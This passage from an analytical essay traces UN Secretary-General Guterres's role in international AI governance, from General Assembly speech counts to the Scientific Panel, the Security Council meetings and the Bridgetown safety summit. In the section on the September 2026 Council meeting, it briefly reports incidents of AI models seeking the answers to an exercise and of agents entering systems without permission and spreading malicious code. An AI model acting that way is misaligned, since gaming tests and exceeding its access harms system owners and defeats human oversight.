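Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports a similar figure from Guterres's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, who said that three leaders had raised AI in 2017. That fits two leaders plus Guterres, so Gill was probably repeating the claim rather than confirming it. The claim is plausible, but for now it depends on Guterres's word. Anyone could test it by searching the UN General Debate Corpus, a collection of the speeches in English that researchers use for word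 counts. *Understanding State Preferences With Text As Data* (2017) describes the first release, which stops at 2014, but updates have since added later years.

Digital Watch found mentions of AI in 39 speeches in 2023. *AI at UNGA* (SDGCounting and Kickert, 2026) cites a UN count of 128 delegations that mentioned AI in 2026, compared with five in 2022. *60% of leaders mention AI at UN General Assembly speech* (Anews, 2026) quotes a spokesperson for the Assembly's president as saying that more than 60 per cent of speakers mentioned AI, and cites a separate analysis that found references by 122 countries.

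| Year | Count | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 3 leaders, including Guterres | Guterres's own claim |
| 2022 | 5 delegations | UN, cited by SDGCounting and Kickert |
| 2023 | 39 speeches | Digital Watch |
| 2026 | 122 countries | Analysis reported by Anews |
| 2026 | 128 delegations | UN, cited by SDGCounting and Kickert |
| 2026 | 135 leaders | Gill, in Global Issues |

The three figures for 2026 differ partly because they measure different things, with Gill's covering the Assembly's whole high-level week, but they are close enough to support the same conclusion. The comparison with other subjects is less reliable. SDGCounting and Kickert write that more leaders spoke about AI than about climate change, but the Assembly's spokesperson said that nearly three-quarters of speakers had raised climate, a larger share than any of these counts gives for AI.

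If the figures for 2017 and 2022 are roughly right, five years of warnings from the Secretary-General coincided with almost no change in what other leaders talked about. The number then rose about eightfold in a year. Digital Watch attributed the increase mainly to the launch of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, two months after that year's debate. Guterres also spoke about AI more often and more urgently in 2023, so he may have contributed to the increase. But his earlier speeches had covered jobs, weapons and rivalry between the great powers, and few leaders had taken up the subject.

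The counts also include both supporters and opponents. The 2026 total includes Trump, who used his speech to reject any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). President Emmanuel Macron of France wanted every region to have its own computing power and language models, and to be able to audit the systems it uses. President Lee Jae Myung of South Korea worried that the benefits of AI might be shared unequally, and promised a global AI hub in his country. By 2026 these leaders agreed that AI belonged on the agenda, but each defined the problem differently.

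### From the Advisory Body to Geneva

Guterres had more influence on institutions than on how many leaders mentioned AI. The table separates what he or his advisers proposed from what governments accepted.

| Step | Proposal | What states agreed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | An advisory body of experts | No agreement needed; he convened it himself |
| September 2024 | Seven measures, including a scientific panel, a twice-yearly dialogue, a fund and an AI office | A panel, a dialogue and a request for voluntary financing options |
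| August 2025 | A quick start for the panel and the dialogue | A 40-member panel that makes no policy recommendations; a yearly dialogue; civilian AI only |
| February 2026 | A list of 40 experts | All 40, by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions |
| July 2026 | Common baselines and testing methods for frontier systems | No binding decision; the co-chairs issued a summary |

Guterres had promised the Advisory Body in his Roadmap for Digital Cooperation in June 2020, more than three years before he convened it, though he needed no vote to do so. The pandemic may explain part of the delay, but the timing suggests that he moved only once ChatGPT had made governments and companies want to take part. The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face execs to brief UNSC on AI dangers, capabilities* reports that the body had 39 members, including technology executives, officials and academics from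 countries such as the United States, Russia and Japan. Governments could dismiss a proposal from Guterres as a bid for a bigger UN more easily than a list that people from rival countries and companies had signed.

The Global Digital Compact is the best evidence for the Secretary-General's influence. He proposed it in September 2021, over a year before ChatGPT's release, and states adopted it three years later under the name he had given it. Probably no one else would have started a negotiation among all 193 member states on digital technology as a whole. But AI was one item among several in his original proposal, which also covered internet access and data protection, and most of the Compact's provisions on AI came out of the negotiations.

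His advisers may well have influenced those provisions through their interim report of December 2023, but not through their final report. The Advisory Body published the final report on 19 September 2024, three days before states adopted the Compact, and negotiators had put a scientific panel and a dialogue into their drafts months earlier. The Compact is part of the Pact for the Future, which Just Security describes as a non-binding agreement with 56 "actions" for states, so governments risked little by accepting its language.

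The idea of a scientific panel also predated the Advisory Body. In December 2018 Canada and France announced plans for an International Panel on AI, modelled on the climate panel. It became the Global Partnership on AI. France's delegate was still mentioning it with pride in the Security Council in September 2025, according to the United Nations. In November 2023 governments meeting at Bletchley Park in Britain commissioned a scientific report on the safety of advanced AI from Yoshua Bengio, who later became co-chair of the UN Panel. The first version came out in May 2024.

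Governments already had an international assessment of AI safety that did not depend on Guterres. The UN version gave all member states a say in creating it, drew experts from every region, and covered development and human rights as well as safety. These additions matter most to countries that did not take part in the Bletchley summit.

The Compact included two lines on the institutions Guterres wanted, and states spent eleven months establishing them. Costa Rica and Spain led the talks, and the Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus in August 2025. It asks the Panel for reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the Panel can tell governments that a risk is growing but can't recommend a ban. The resolution also excludes military AI, the subject Guterres had pursued longest, from the new institutions' mandate.

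At the launch a month later, Annalena Baerbock, the Assembly's president, credited the members, saying that states had agreed on the Compact and that, building on it, "we created" the Panel and the Dialogue (*Remarks by the President of the General Assembly*, Baerbock, 2025). She did not mention that the Secretary-General had proposed the Compact. Guterres began his account in Geneva with "my High-Level Advisory Body". Each emphasised their own office's contribution, and both were partly right, since Guterres had started the process and the members had decided how far it would go.

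The consensus ended in February 2026, when the United States asked the Assembly to vote on the Panel's members. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. China, Russia and most American allies voted in favour, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 countries cast no vote. The American delegate said the Panel went beyond the UN's mandate. The vote left the Panel free to work. By Finnemore and Sikkink's standard it was also a warning, because the 117 countries in favour are well over a third of the UN's members but do not include the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power.

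The Geneva Dialogue of July 2026 is the closest match between an early speech and a later result. In a June 2017 message quoted in *Using ChatGPT for Thematic Analysis* (2024), Guterres said that the UN "stands ready to be a universal platform for discussion" of AI, and nine years later the Dialogue made it one. He said after the Dialogue that 111 of the countries taking part had never joined any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). That is an exaggeration, since the whole General Assembly had adopted two resolutions on AI by consensus in 2024. The Advisory Body had made the point more carefully in its final report, counting 118 countries that belonged to none of seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN.

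This exclusion is the best argument that Guterres made a difference, because the rich countries that organised Bletchley and the G7's work on AI had shown little interest in a forum open to every country. In 2023 the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI said the UN meetings were the most important because "it is the only body that is inclusive", Quartz reported. But even without the UN's offer, such a forum might have formed around China, which proposed its own World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025.

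### Who put AI before the Security Council

Guterres could have brought AI to the Security Council himself under Article 99 of the Charter. He used that power over Gaza in December 2023 but never for AI. Each of the Council's main meetings on the subject came from the country that held its monthly presidency:

| Meeting | Presidency | The country's own interest |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | United Kingdom | It was preparing the Bletchley summit |
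| December 2024 | United States | It was promoting its own approach to safe AI |
| September 2025 | South Korea | It had co-hosted an AI summit in Seoul the year before |
| September 2026 | France | It wanted a response to that summer's incidents |
| November 2026 | Latvia | It chose technology and conflict resolution as a theme |

Britain announced the Bletchley summit in June 2023, the month before it took the Security Council presidency, and it would very probably have held the July meeting even without encouragement from Guterres. He attended the summit, but its British organisers got 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union to sign a declaration that referred to potentially "catastrophic" harm from the most capable models. No UN text backed by both the United States and China has gone further.

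South Korea made the September 2025 debate the "signature event" of its Security Council presidency, according to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), and the country's president chaired it. Guterres and two scientists briefed the Council. Members then disagreed on whether governance should be central or national, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*. A Stimson Center commentary criticized the UN for using procedures from "an era of telegrams" on problems that change as fast as software.

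The Security Council's presidency changes every month, and its ten elected members serve only two years, but a Secretary-General can make the same requests at every meeting on AI. Guterres raised human control of nuclear weapons under British, American, South Korean and Latvian presidencies. This repetition seldom causes a meeting to be held, but it may explain why certain demands keep returning whichever country holds the presidency.

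### The Council meeting of 23 September 2026

The day after Guterres's farewell address, the heads of the companies whose warnings he had been relaying since 2023 spoke to the Council themselves. Their appearance could look like the high point of his campaign, if judged only by the themes he had raised.

France convened the meeting, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, chaired it. He later gave his reasons in *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). He cited that summer's Hugging Face breach, in which he said OpenAI's models were seeking the answers to an exercise. He also cited incidents that summer in which he said versions of Anthropic's Claude had entered a company's systems without permission and tried to distribute malicious code under false identities. Barrot wrote that France considered the risk serious enough for the Council, and that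 he had decided to summon the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. On the day of the meeting, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics portal in June, according to RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ*.

Bengio, Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face briefed the Council. A French official had announced the four speakers the day before, according to The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026), and Xinhua's Chinese-language account lists the same four. Neither article mentions a speech by Guterres. He probably did not speak, though only the official record could show whether he did.

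Guterres's requests still came up. Amodei asked for common standards for testing models, stronger evaluation and verification, international reporting of serious safety incidents and a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Hürriyet Daily News. Guterres had requested all of these in some form since July, except the ban. Altman said that competing countries had come together before "in the face of a powerful new technology", according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026). Guterres had made a similar argument about Cold War rivals the previous day. Delangue argued that the greatest danger was unequal access to powerful AI, between attackers and defenders and between strong states and the rest, according to Asharq Al-Awsat.

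None of the executives needed to learn these ideas from Guterres. Altman had been asking for international inspection since 2023, and testing and incident reporting were standard proposals among AI safety researchers. Guterres and the executives were probably drawing on the same circle of experts, and Guterres had borrowed some of the ideas from the executives.

Barrot told the Council that companies must develop AI at a pace that matches people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks, according to Xinhua. That is almost exactly what Guterres means by responsible pacing. Barrot may have taken the idea from the farewell address, from Amodei's essay ten days earlier, or from neither. He also compared the moment to the start of the atomic age, Asharq Al-Awsat reported, and said the international community had to organise AI as it had once organised the atom.

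The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said that technology leaders were right to warn that the world could not leave the prevention of disasters to them. Guterres had based his argument on the same warnings in June 2023. He was useful as an intermediary then because no AI company had yet addressed the Council. Once Altman and Amodei could address it themselves, ministers could cite them directly.

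China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders. Russia's deputy representative agreed that people must control AI, but said that each state should choose its own controls and that any dialogue should be between governments and by consensus. Russia's position would leave little room for the independent oversight that Guterres wanted.

The United States rejected the main idea. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that governments could not govern a technology they did not understand. The Indian Express's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that he wanted the Council and similar bodies to share good practice and build national expertise rather than "establishing a global regulatory scheme". His first point fairly describes most governments, but it is also a reason for the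 shared testing and evidence that Guterres proposed. The exchange of good practice he preferred also overlaps with the UN's training network, so the dispute is chiefly about who would have authority over American companies.

RMF24 reported that the session produced no agreement and no common limit on the pace of development. The session is mixed evidence of Guterres's influence. He had spoken first, and several speakers wanted what he wanted. But France acted because of the incidents and chose the speakers, and the companies had already started calling for a slowdown. The meeting would almost certainly have happened without him. He may deserve some credit for the presence of one of the four briefers, who attended as co-chair of a UN scientific panel.

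### What governments left out or settled elsewhere

In 2023 Guterres had favoured an AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, but states never created one. His Advisory Body considered a new international agency and decided not to recommend one at that stage. The deadline for an autonomous weapons treaty was about to pass. The Global Fund still had no named donors after a UN summit in Barbados in November 2026, according to Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*.

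On 25 September, the day after Trump received Xi in Washington, the United States announced an incident channel and a regular dialogue with China, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Guterres had recommended this sort of measure to rival powers in his farewell address. However, Washington had proposed incident notifications before he spoke, so he can claim to have supported the idea but not to have started it.

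On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The external auditor sounds like the "credible and independent oversight" that Guterres had asked for a week earlier, but the accord is voluntary, covers only six American companies and gives other countries no role in checking them.

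These arrangements were only partly defeats for him. An incident channel between Washington and Beijing could prevent a crisis with or without UN involvement, and he had said himself that the most capable countries had the greatest responsibility. The loss is mainly to other countries, because a government in Africa or the Caribbean learns nothing from a private message between two presidents, even if the incident affects its own banks.

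The companies also looked outside the UN. At the G7 summit in France in June 2026, Altman said that countries needed an "international forum" to draw up rules for AI, Newsday (2026) reported. The UN was to open its own forum, the Dialogue, in Geneva less than three weeks later. Either he did not consider it the right place, or he expected little from it. In September, President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil complained to the Assembly that a handful of technology companies were bypassing the UN and its Scientific Panel, according to Global Times.

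### Bridgetown and the request for a framework

Guterres again sought an international agreement at a summit on AI safety that he and Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, hosted in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. He asked states to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risk, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The framework would include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of advanced models. The next day he told the Security Council to use the Panel and the Dialogue to build the cooperation this required, Xinhua reported.

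Before the summit, the Secretary-General's envoy, Gill, described something much looser, a framework that countries could use to build their own safety systems. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," he said, according to Global Issues. The name has a reassuring precedent in the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in January 2023. A voluntary framework avoids the quarrel over global regulation, but it is hard to see how it could provide independent oversight of companies that don't want it.

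Shared tests and training could still help low-income countries even if the United States stayed away. Gill cited World Bank figures showing that these countries have six teams for responding to cyber incidents, while high-income countries have 500. Guterres said in Bridgetown that he sought only compatible national approaches, not a single model for all, according to Berliner Zeitung. By then the UN's training network had 27 centres, up from just over 20 in July.

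The summit drew on work that other governments had started. Gill pointed to Norway and Finland's call for the control of frontier models, which 32 states and the European Commission had signed. Telecompaper's *UN Special Summit on AI Safety* reported that Finland's minister, Lulu Ranne, said the summit had heeded the call. Thirty-two states are about a sixth of the UN's membership, half of Finnemore and Sikkink's threshold. France had its own Paris Call for AI Security, backed by 18 heads of state or government and 11 AI leaders. In a video message, Macron argued that companies should have to accept its principles before selling in a country's market.

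That proposal includes a penalty, unlike any of Guterres's. Governments can close their markets without a treaty or a UN vote. Mottley made a similar demand on behalf of small states when she said that a buyer must be able to switch an AI model off in an emergency, and that this "has to be a condition of the sale". Barbados is too small a customer to insist on this alone. A large group of countries setting the same condition would be harder for a company to ignore. The UN is an obvious place to organise such a group, although Guterres did not propose doing so.

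The summit produced a political appeal but no firm funding commitments. A senior American diplomat and Chinese experts were due to attend, but Berliner Zeitung found no evidence afterwards that either country had committed to the framework. The newspaper also cited an article in which Gill and Renata Dwan recalled that both countries had stayed out of earlier central safety initiatives. Bletchley was an exception, and it remains the precedent a UN framework would have to match.

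Guterres said he would advise his successor to pay special attention to the control of AI, according to Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi”*. He gave governments a year to develop the framework, and that year ends in November 2027, almost eleven months after he leaves office. Before then the Dialogue is due to meet again in New York, and Britain has said it will put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency.
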